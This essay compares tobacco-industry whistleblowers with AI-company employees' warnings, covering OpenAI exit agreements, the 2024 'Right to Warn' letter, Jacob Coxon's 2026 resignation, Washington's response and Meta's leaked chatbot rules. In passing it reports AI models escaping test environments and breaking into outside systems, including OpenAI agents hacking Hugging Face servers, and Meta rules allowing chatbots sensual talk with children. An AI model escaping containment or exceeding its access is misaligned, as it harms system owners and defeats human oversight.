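Congress gave the FDA power over cigarettes in June 2009, 15 years after newspapers first reported on the Brown and Williamson papers. By then, the cigarette companies had agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion. Mike Moore, the Mississippi attorney general who helped take the papers to Washington, gave Merrell Williams much of the credit. After Williams died in 2013, Moore wrote that the papers had "changed the course of our litigation", according to the Portland Press Herald. But Moore was paying tribute to a man who had helped him win, and some of the changes had begun before any of the leaked papers became public.

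| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February 1994 | David Kessler says the FDA is considering whether to regulate cigarettes as a drug |
| 28 February to 28 April 1994 | ABC reports on nicotine, Henry Waxman releases the Philip Morris rat study, and the executives and then the company's former scientists testify |
| 7 May 1994 | The first newspaper report on the Brown and Williamson papers appears |
| 23 May 1994 | Mississippi sues the industry |
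| 8 November 1994 | Republicans win the House, and Waxman loses his chairmanship |
| August 1996 | A Florida jury finds against Brown and Williamson, and the FDA issues its tobacco rule |
| 20 June 1997 | The companies and state attorneys general announce a deal that needs Congress's approval |
| 17 June 1998 | The Senate bill that grew out of the deal fails |
| 23 November 1998 | The companies settle with 46 states |
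| 21 March 2000 | The Supreme Court rules that the FDA has no authority over tobacco |
| 22 June 2009 | President Obama signs a law giving the FDA that authority |

### What had begun before the leak

Kessler announced the FDA's new interest in cigarettes in a letter to an anti-smoking group, three days before ABC's broadcast and a month before Waxman released Victor DeNoble's study, so the public disclosures cannot explain why the agency took up the subject. But the FDA still had to prove that the companies intended nicotine to affect the body, and insiders supplied some of its best evidence. The Roanoke Times (1994) reported that in November 1994 one of Kessler's advisers promised that when the FDA finally acted, "the case will be airtight".

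The rule also needed a president willing to defend it. Bill Clinton backed a proposal in August 1995 and announced the final version a year later, during his re-election campaign. The aim was to halve smoking among young people within seven years, according to a memo in the files of his Domestic Policy Council. Shops had to check buyers' ages, and companies could no longer hand out free samples. In 1994 reporters had expected the FDA to reduce nicotine gradually until cigarettes were no longer addictive, but the final rule did not require any reduction. The insiders' evidence about nicotine helped the agency claim its authority, which the White House used for the politically safer cause of protecting children. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *National Poll Shows That Public Supports FDA Rule* (1996) reported 85 percent support in a poll commissioned by a group that favored the rule.

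Moore and Richard Scruggs were already preparing Mississippi's lawsuit when they met Williams, so the leak does not seem to have prompted it, even though the state sued 16 days after the first newspaper report. The idea came from Michael Lewis, a Mississippi lawyer who had lost a friend to an illness he blamed on smoking. *Tobacco Litigation Trials* counts him among the leaders of a new group of plaintiffs' lawyers who began working together in the early 1990s and borrowed methods from the asbestos lawsuits. In another important case, flight attendants who blamed their illnesses on passengers' smoke had brought a class action even earlier. Its case number, as given by HHS, the US health department, dates from 1991.

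Lewis's legal theory did not depend on secret documents. Because the plaintiff was a state seeking its medical costs, not a smoker, the companies could not use their usual defence that the plaintiff had accepted the risk. The documents added evidence that a company had privately called nicotine addictive, which made a trial riskier for the whole industry. Moore was probably right that they changed the course of the litigation, but he would have sued without them.

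### Waxman loses his chairmanship

Six months after the leak, Republicans won control of the House for the first time in 40 years, a result that had little to do with cigarettes. Waxman lost the chairmanship of the subcommittee, which had been his power base for 16 years, according to the Pink Sheet's *Rep. Bliley Likely to Replace Dingell as Congressional Overlord on FDA Issues*. The day after the election, Thomas Bliley, who had defended the executives in April, said, "I don't think we need any more legislation regulating tobacco." The year's revelations had not made it politically dangerous to support the industry, since Bliley received more tobacco money than anyone else in Congress and was about to become one of its most powerful members.

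In 1994 the subcommittee gave DeNoble and Paul Mele a place to testify and gave Scruggs somewhere to take two boxes of disputed papers. The hearings then stopped, and when Jeffrey Wigand was ready to speak publicly in 1995, he had no comparable ally in charge of a House committee. His evidence came out through a Mississippi court, a newspaper and eventually CBS. Williams was lucky to have found his lawyers when he did, because a year later they would have needed another way to get the papers out.

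The Los Angeles Times' *GOP Wins Spell Brighter Days for Tobacco Firms* reported that the industry also went on the offensive. Philip Morris gave the Republican National Committee $338,000 in the first three months of 1995. Both houses passed bills to limit punitive damages, which would have reduced the incentive to sue cigarette companies, and the House voted for cost-benefit rules that could have blocked FDA regulation of tobacco. Advocacy groups, some of which took money from tobacco companies, ran advertisements accusing the FDA of approving medicines too slowly. An FDA official complained, "Their job is to keep us occupied doing other things." The groups replied that donors did not set their policies, and Republicans said they were only keeping their promise to cut regulation. These replies have some merit, because people had been complaining about slow drug approvals long before the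 FDA took an interest in cigarettes.

Waxman's defeat hurt the campaign against the industry less than it might have a few years earlier. The FDA maintained that it did not need Congress's permission to regulate tobacco, and Congress could not easily stop a state from suing in its own courts. Four states had sued by mid-1995. *If Citizens Will Butt In*, an editorial in The Christian Science Monitor, noted that the pressure on tobacco companies was now coming from states, towns and the courts.

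### What juries did with the documents

Grady Carter, a retired air traffic controller, had already lost part of a lung to cancer when he watched the seven executives testify in 1994. Their denials appalled him, according to Frontline's *Grady Carter*. The hearing may have given him a reason to sue, but his lawyer, Norwood Wilner, was about to bring a series of cases and would presumably have found another client. Wilner showed the jury 21 of the leaked documents. On 9 August 1996, the jury found that Lucky Strikes were defective and that Brown and Williamson had been negligent in not telling people how dangerous the cigarettes were (Roanoke Times' *Florida Jury Awards $750,000 to Lung Cancer Victim* (1996)).

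Brown and Williamson asked for the verdict to be reversed, arguing that the papers had unfairly prejudiced the jury, but the judge refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Denies B&W’s Bid for Verdict Reversal*. The request is limited evidence that the papers hurt the company, because a company that loses a trial will usually object to whatever the other side was allowed to show. Investors took the verdict much more seriously than the hearing. Philip Morris shares had risen $2 after the executives testified. CNNfn's *Philip Morris burns Dow* (1996) reported that they fell $13.75 on the day of the verdict, although the company called the verdict an aberration.

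Wilner then lost two cases against R.J. Reynolds. In the first, in May 1997, a jury in the same courthouse cleared the company of blame for the death of Jean Connor, who had smoked two to three packs a day for more than 20 years. "It means the world hasn't changed," said David Adelman, who analysed tobacco shares. The jurors would not talk to reporters, but observers quoted in *The Tobacco Verdict* (Baker, 1997) thought the outcome differed from Carter's because he had tried harder to quit. Carter had tried methods from hypnosis to nicotine patches, while Connor had not tried to stop until three weeks before the examination that led to her diagnosis.

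The defendant may also have made a difference. Williams had copied Brown and Williamson's files, while Reynolds had suffered no comparable leak. In June 1998 Wilner's firm beat Brown and Williamson again, winning about $1 million for the family of a smoker named Maddox. Wilner had by then won both trials against Brown and Williamson and lost both against Reynolds. These results suggest that the leak may have mattered, but four trials are too few to test that. One of Wilner's partners gave a different reason for the Maddox verdict, saying that the company's aggressive tactics had "backfired", according to the Media Awareness Project's *Jury Punishes Cigarette Maker; Marriage Tax Penalty*.

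In July 2000 a Miami jury ordered five companies to pay $145 billion in punitive damages, an award that Florida courts later threw out. Some jurors said they were punishing the companies for lying, according to NNBW's *Some jurors said they punished Big Tobacco for lying*. One was also angry that company lawyers had blamed a clockmaker's throat cancer on wood dust. Evidence of past denials did not always persuade juries. In 2003 jurors in Los Angeles watched a video clip of tobacco executives and still cleared Philip Morris on most of the claims, though they deadlocked on whether it had fraudulently concealed the dangers of smoking (NNBW's *L.A. jury clears tobacco companies of blame for smoker's cancer*).

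Between 1995 and 2005 plaintiffs won 31 of the 75 tobacco cases that reached a verdict, though only seven of them had received any money by the end of that period. Only one jury had awarded damages in the four decades before Carter's verdict. After it, the Roanoke Times reported, a Merrill Lynch analyst said a smoker was bound to win eventually if enough cases went to trial. Persistence alone is unlikely to explain a success rate of 41 percent. The most obvious other explanation is the documents, but from 1998 lawyers could also use the millions of pages that Minnesota had obtained, and the leak was only partly responsible for those.

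### Why the companies wanted a deal

By June 1997 about 40 states had sued. A smoker like Carter could win $750,000 from a company, but a state could demand billions, and the industry could no longer count on its opponents running out of money. The states' private lawyers had made fortunes from asbestos lawsuits and were working for a share of the winnings. Another group of about 60 law firms, each pledging $100,000 a year, had filed a national class action in March 1994, before the executives testified. An appeals court later ruled that the smokers could not sue as one nationwide class, but the firms then brought cases state by state.

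The companies had other reasons to negotiate. Liggett broke with the other companies in March 1997, and in April a federal judge ruled that the FDA could regulate cigarettes. It is hard to say how much the leaked papers added to this pressure. They probably made the companies more pessimistic about facing a jury, which the attorneys general could use in the talks. But without the states' lawsuits, no one would have had a claim large enough to threaten the whole industry.

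Public anger played a smaller part than one might expect. *Tobacco Issues* (Coleman 1998), a collection of polls prepared for Congress, shows that in July 1997, a month after the deal, 54 percent of Americans disagreed that tobacco companies should have to refund the states for treating poor people with smoking-related diseases, while 41 percent agreed. The attorneys general had won the $368.5 billion offer with a legal claim for such refunds.

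### What the polls can and cannot measure

The disclosures could change few minds about the basic facts of smoking, because most Americans already accepted them. In 1990, 94 percent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and in 1999 the figure was 92 percent. The executives' denial that nicotine was addictive also contradicted what most smokers believed about themselves. In 1991, 70 percent of smokers considered themselves addicted, and in 1996 the share was 69 percent.

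People did not immediately smoke less, either. Americans bought 485 billion cigarettes in 1994, the first year in a decade in which sales did not fall. Moore later said the documents had led to declines in smoking, according to KTAR's *Tobacco whistleblower dies in Mississippi* (2013). They may have done so indirectly, because the companies raised prices to pay for the settlements. But the share of adults who smoked had already dropped from 45 percent in 1954 to 27 percent in 1989. It was still 27 percent in 1996 and fell to 23 percent by September 1999.

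The long decline in smoking is better understood as one of the causes of the political change. By 1994 nearly three-quarters of adults did not smoke, so restrictions on smoking did not inconvenience them, and many had begun to worry about other people's smoke. Support for banning smoking in restaurants rose from 17 percent in 1987 to 38 percent in 1994, then changed little over the next five years. Insiders contributed little to that increase. The Environmental Protection Agency had classed second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer in January 1993, and the campaign for smoke-free public places was well under way.

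Changes in opinion of the companies themselves are harder to trace. In October 1997, 64 percent of Americans had negative feelings about them and 13 percent had positive ones, but without the same question from 1993 nobody can tell how much of the hostility was new. In a poll for the American Cancer Society, found in White House files, 80 percent said they trusted the society more than the tobacco companies on tobacco issues, but that result would be expected in any year.

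The evidence of a change is better after Liggett's settlement. Between June 1996 and March 1997, the share of Americans who thought the companies deliberately marketed to children rose from 54 to 69 percent, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *First Poll Since Liggett Settlement Shows Anger at Tobacco Industry Skyrocketing* (1997). The campaign paid for the poll and wanted that answer, but a 15-point rise in nine months is large. The rise came nearly three years after Williams's papers reached the newspapers.

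Gallup also asked who was to blame for smokers' health problems. Most people mainly blamed the smokers in both polls, but their share fell from 64 percent in the earlier poll to 55 percent in September 1999, while the share who mainly blamed the companies rose from 25 to 30 percent. Gallup's article dates the earlier poll to 1994, but the table below it gives May 1997. If the table is right, the earlier poll came after Carter's verdict and Liggett's admissions and cannot be used to measure the effect of the 1994 disclosures.

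Most Americans had supported regulation for 30 years before the leak, so the leak cannot have created that majority. *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* (Marshall, 2014) reports that one day before the Surgeon General's first report came out in January 1964, an industry survey found Americans in favour of a warning on cigarette packs by 65 percent to 22.

### Fifteen years without a major law

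Few people voted on the issue, so majorities in polls did not produce a law. In October 1997, 64 percent of Americans said they would be less likely to support a candidate closely associated with tobacco companies. But in April 1998, 63 percent said that a member of Congress opposing comprehensive tobacco legislation would make little difference to their vote. A politician could vote against a tobacco bill fairly safely, as long as he did not seem to be doing the industry a favour. Tobacco growers and manufacturers cared much more, and they had strong allies from the states where they employed people. Marshall compared 59 proposed federal tobacco measures with national polls and found that about half of the proposals failed. He cites earlier research in which the public was much more likely to get its way when it opposed change.

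The best chance came in 1998, with the Senate bill to put the previous year's deal into law. Senators made the terms harsher, and by April the companies had withdrawn their support. The bill would have added $1.10 to the price of a pack. The public was split, with 47 percent for it and 46 percent against, but 70 percent thought its supporters mainly wanted the tax revenue and only 20 percent thought they mainly wanted to stop teenagers from smoking. Opponents called the bill a tax increase, which fit what voters already suspected. On 17 June its supporters got 57 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate, and the bill died.

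The disclosures may even have made that compromise harder. The companies would accept regulation only in return for protection from lawsuits, and as people learned more about the companies' past, the companies seemed to deserve that protection less. In August 1997, 54 percent of Americans said a national settlement was not worth protecting the companies from group lawsuits, while 31 percent said it was. The settlement with the states in November 1998 then removed much of the urgency, because it gave the states money and restricted some advertising without a vote in Congress.

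The Supreme Court's decision in 2000 shows the limits of what insiders had achieved. The five-justice majority ruled on what Congress had meant the FDA to regulate, so evidence of the companies' intentions could not save the agency's tobacco rule. Marshall notes that the ruling went against public opinion by 69 percent to 25. After the ruling, the FDA could gain authority over tobacco only through a new law, whatever else insiders revealed.

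Whether such a law passed depended largely on who held power in Washington. In 2004 the Senate voted 78 to 15 to let the FDA regulate tobacco, but House negotiators removed the provision from the final bill. Four years later a Democratic House passed a similar measure, and President George W. Bush's administration threatened to veto it. In *Tobacco and 1994*, a political blog post, Pearce argues that the industry was wrong to side so openly with the Republicans, because it lost its protection when Democrats won in 2006 and 2008. This is his opinion, but the order of events supports him. The industry was also no longer united. Philip Morris had decided that it could accept FDA regulation and supported the bill, while its competitors complained that limits on advertising would lock in its lead.

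Congress passed the law by large majorities in June 2009. A Gallup poll that month found less enthusiasm among voters than in Congress, with approval at 62 percent among people with postgraduate education but only 36 percent among those with no more than a high school education, according to CSP Daily News' *Blowing Smoke*. Waxman, who now chaired the full committee that Bliley had once run, sponsored the bill. The law's opening findings cite Judge Gladys Kessler's 2006 racketeering judgment, which rested mainly on documents that courts had forced the companies to produce.

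## Public warnings by AI company employees

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in April 2024, and Jacob Coxon resigned from its rival Anthropic in September 2026. Both accused the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of acting irresponsibly. Unlike Merrell Williams, they did not bring out boxes of documents, and their companies' chief executives had already given many of the same warnings about the danger.

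### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo had worked on AI governance at OpenAI since 2022. He left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly when it came close to building AI that could match people at most kinds of work. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. Employees earned the units gradually, and a few years' worth could make someone a millionaire.

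OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release giving up any legal claims against it. The release also required them never to criticise the company or reveal that this non-disparagement agreement existed. Anyone who did not sign within 60 days could lose units they had already earned. Even those who signed could usually turn their units into cash only at sales OpenAI arranged, and the company could exclude them from those sales.

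Kokotajlo refused to sign, though his units were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Brown and Williamson had put similar pressure on Jeffrey Wigand by cutting off his pay and health insurance until he accepted a stricter contract. But Wigand's agreement protected company information, while OpenAI's also covered opinions, so a former employee who signed it could not safely criticise OpenAI even over publicly known facts.

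Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in *Vox* on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned units and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. On 22 May Piper published company papers, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel units. His signature made his explanation less convincing, though it does not prove that he had read the clause. OpenAI then wrote to former employees to release them from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

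Brown and Williamson took almost two years to drop its claims against Wigand, while OpenAI abandoned the clause in about a week. OpenAI probably had less to lose, since it could drop the clause without changing its products or admitting anything a court could use. It also needed researchers whom its competitors were trying to hire.

### What the 13 signers asked for

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously.

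The signers argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems and had little obligation to tell governments. Employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but whistleblower laws mostly protected those who reported illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signers did not involve any. Members of Congress later introduced bills to protect employees who reported such risks.

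The letter asked AI companies for four commitments. The companies would not forbid criticism about risks or punish critics by withholding money the critics had earned. They would create a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let current and former staff discuss risks in public, provided the staff protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

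The last request was the most controversial, because it left employees to decide whether the other channels had failed. Williams had likewise decided for himself that his client's papers should not be privileged. The signers tried to limit the problem by accepting that employees should first use a company's anonymous process once an adequate one existed. OpenAI said it agreed that debate was important and pointed to its anonymous hotline.

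Kokotajlo also told *The New York Times* that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine in India without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it after the newspaper published the story. The breach was minor compared with the harm Kokotajlo feared, since he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 percent. But outsiders could check whether the breach had happened, and it was a better test of whether a company was keeping its promises.

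### Coxon's seven posts

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He used "self-improving superintelligence" to mean AI that is far more capable than any human and can design its own successors.

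According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), Coxon wrote in the rest of the thread that he expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" soon, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In later posts, which the blogger paddo quotes in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon said Anthropic understood the stakes but kept racing because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He objected to a private company making such a decision for everyone, and said a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

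According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon complained that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under. Coxon did not accuse either company of faking that work.

The first post had 169 million views on X by 13 September. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, posted a similar warning when he resigned in May 2024, and it got about 6 million views. View counts overstate how many people read the posts, but the difference is still very large.

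paddo attributes it to the reaction of Coxon's colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the moment called for "extreme caution".

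It surely helped that current employees agreed, but the public also had recent reasons to listen. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

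Hubinger's reply is good evidence of what a senior researcher believed, but his 10 percent figure was a personal estimate. Kokotajlo also considered the risk serious, and his estimate was several times higher.

### Doubts about the resignation

Critics pointed out that Coxon had barely worked at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months, so most of his three years in the industry were at OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Unlike DeNoble, who could describe the day his manager told him to kill the rats, Coxon was mainly predicting what competition would make a company do, which is an important limit on his evidence.

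The headline on Mills's article says that Coxon gave up his equity, but he had not yet earned any at Anthropic. Employees had to stay for six months to earn it, and he left two months early. Leaving still cost him the equity he would have earned, whereas Kokotajlo had risked money that was already his. Because Coxon had no Anthropic shares, he can't have been trying to raise their value. He still held equity in OpenAI, one of the companies he was criticising, but he would probably lose money if governments took his advice, so the stake is a weak reason to doubt his sincerity.

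Some sceptics suspected a coordinated campaign. *The Wall Street Journal* published an article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. He had evidently spoken to a reporter beforehand, as people who want publicity often do. Wigand and Williams had much more help from lawyers and journalists, and that did not make their evidence false. Anthropic staff also agreed with Coxon, which advance planning could not explain.

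Forlini (2026), who covers AI for *Fortune*, complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without saying what anyone should do. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, which was a step for governments and little help to ordinary readers. He did not explain how the ban would work or how other countries would be persuaded to join.

### The response in Washington

More politicians reacted to the thread than to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Most were Democrats. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Among Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, called the thread "scary as hell". Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas said Congress could not ignore "the realities of AI", and Representative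 Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a special session.

Cruz was already negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", so Coxon did not inspire it. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the negotiators considered a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

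OpenAI was the strongest supporter of these talks. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself. The companies Coxon had accused together were therefore on different sides of the main Senate bill.

Two other senators, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote a letter asking for a vote on their own bill to create a federal programme for testing advanced AI. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, dates the new cooperation between the parties to the week after the employees spoke out, but in the passage he quotes from the letter, the senators cite AI agents that had hacked websites. Coxon's influence is hard to isolate, because the senators might have written much the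 same letter without the resignation.

The politicians who could have moved a bill quickly did not want one. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and the House was about to leave for a six-week recess lasting until after the November election. On 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks had stalled and the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

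### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The document said it "may make sense" to make these steps law eventually, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

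Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody could enforce it in court. Some of the companies already followed part of it. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should rely so heavily on self-policing, and Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

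The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The cigarette makers had also promised in 1954 to pay for independent research and share the results, but their lawyers later helped choose the projects. An external auditor could be more independent than the tobacco industry's research council, but that depends on whether the public sees the reports and who picks the auditor, a choice the accord left to the companies.

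### What had become law by December

By early December, three months after Coxon resigned, Congress had passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI, but it had more specific proposals to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government testers inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models cause to outsiders when acting autonomously. It would also let the government limit how fast a model's abilities grow, the provision closest to what Coxon wanted. But most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.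 A revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which the Senate negotiators had considered doing in September.

Three states had adopted AI laws before Coxon posted anything. California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. Illinois adopted a law in July that will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

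A White House body called the SI Force (for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI) told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A federal law had also become more likely, because Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January. In the 1994 election, by contrast, Democrats had lost control of Congress, which was a setback for the tobacco industry's critics.

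### Dangers that the executives had already admitted

Addison Yeaman's 1963 memo was so damaging because the tobacco industry was still publicly denying in 1994 what he had written privately. The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, had spoken publicly about their products' dangers for years. In February 2015, before co-founding OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee under oath that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Later that month he and Amodei signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

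After Coxon resigned, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Anthropic's IPO prospectus, which leaked that month, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". So Coxon exposed no secret belief of the kind Yeaman had written down. His closest claim was that executives softened their language for the press and expressed more fear in private, but that is a difference of tone, and he published no document to prove it.

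An AI executive can acknowledge that the technology might kill everyone and still conceal a recent incident in his own laboratory. On the day of the accord, according to Basu, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had not disclosed those warnings itself, although both it and Anthropic had announced that their models had escaped from test environments. The two companies also said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards, as the Associated Press reported.

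That report is closer to the tobacco disclosures than Coxon's posts are, because it concerns specific warnings that outsiders could not see. Rugaber and colleagues report that, on the same day, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, sometimes by not training a model. This general assurance does not explain why executives had set the earlier warnings aside.

### Honest warning or lobbying?

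One reason to take the executives at their word is that they have been warning about AI for a long time. Altman described the danger before he had an AI product to sell, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company they presented as more careful. Some of their later decisions were also costly. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns, and Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Researchers such as Hubinger, who know the technology well, give the same warnings as their bosses, often more bluntly.

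The prospectus is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because American companies must tell investors about serious risks, and a warning helps protect the company if investors later sue. Yeaman suggested a warning on cigarette packs partly for that protection. Still, if the danger were only a sales pitch, it would be odd to present it to people deciding whether to buy the shares.

Others see the warnings as a way to influence the rules. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety measures, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Some sceptics say that a company which calls its product dangerous is also advertising how powerful it is. Regulation can also profit an industry leader, as Philip Morris's competitors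 complained when it supported the FDA bill.

Both readings can be true, because someone who sincerely fears a technology may also believe that his own company should write the rules for it. The details of what each company supports are therefore better evidence. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress but specified that this "does not mean halting model training". As paddo points out, he agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about the remedy. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic keep building, which suits its business, though he may also believe that stopping would give the lead to someone less careful.

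OpenAI's record is similarly mixed. The day after Coxon resigned, the company said it was pressing for mandatory national safety requirements. But the Senate bill it favoured might have replaced stricter state laws. Three weeks later, OpenAI's president signed an accord with no mandatory requirements.

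## A leaked rulebook at Meta and dismissals at OpenAI

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he published his opinions but no documents. Two other cases at AI companies involved information that outsiders had not seen. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta quickly confirmed that the rules document was genuine. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate a break-in by its own AI models. OpenAI and the researchers still disagree about what, if anything, the three did wrong.

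### What Meta's rules allowed

The leaked document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Meta used it to tell staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training its AI products. According to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the rules let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also let it produce false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The Decoder (2025) reports that one example allowed a chatbot to describe an eight-year-old as a "work of art".

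Reuters put questions to Meta earlier that August. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and said it had since removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children, according to Global News. This confirmation came before most people had heard of the document, whereas Stanton Glantz was sure the Brown and Williamson papers were genuine only after the company demanded them back.

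Meta said it had included the passages in error. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the company that this was "inexplicable", because its legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reportedly approved the rules. An example about an eight-year-old is harder to explain as an error than a single bad sentence, because somebody had to invent it and decide that the answer was acceptable. The reviewers may still have approved a document of that length without reading every example.

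The rules show what Meta was prepared to allow. Nobody could have learned this by testing the chatbot, because Meta could have called a disturbing answer a malfunction. Trainers used the rules to decide what to accept, but a chatbot may behave better or worse than its trainers intend. The rules therefore do not show how often Meta's chatbots spoke to children in this way, or whether any child came to harm.

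The rules also weakened social media companies' familiar defence that users are responsible for what they post. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, pointed out that producing troubling material is different from letting a user post it. She was puzzled that Meta would allow some of the material, such as the passage on race and intelligence, but said the legal questions were unsettled.

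### A Senate inquiry the next day

Reuters published its report on 14 August. The next day Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ordering the company to preserve all relevant records and hand over documents so that Congress could investigate (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). He complained that Meta had retracted the rules only after the public found out about them.

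Merrell Williams took about four years to find anyone willing to take his papers. Hawley could move much faster because Meta had already admitted that the document was real and he did not need a scientist to explain why the rule about children was wrong. Members of both parties objected to the rule. Markey, who had written to Meta about chatbots before, again urged the company to keep minors off them altogether.

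Meta later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, The Decoder reported. Meta's profits did not depend on romantic chats with children, so this change was easier for it than removing nicotine would have been for cigarette makers.

### The Hugging Face breach and the August letters

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for a task. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said it was responsible.

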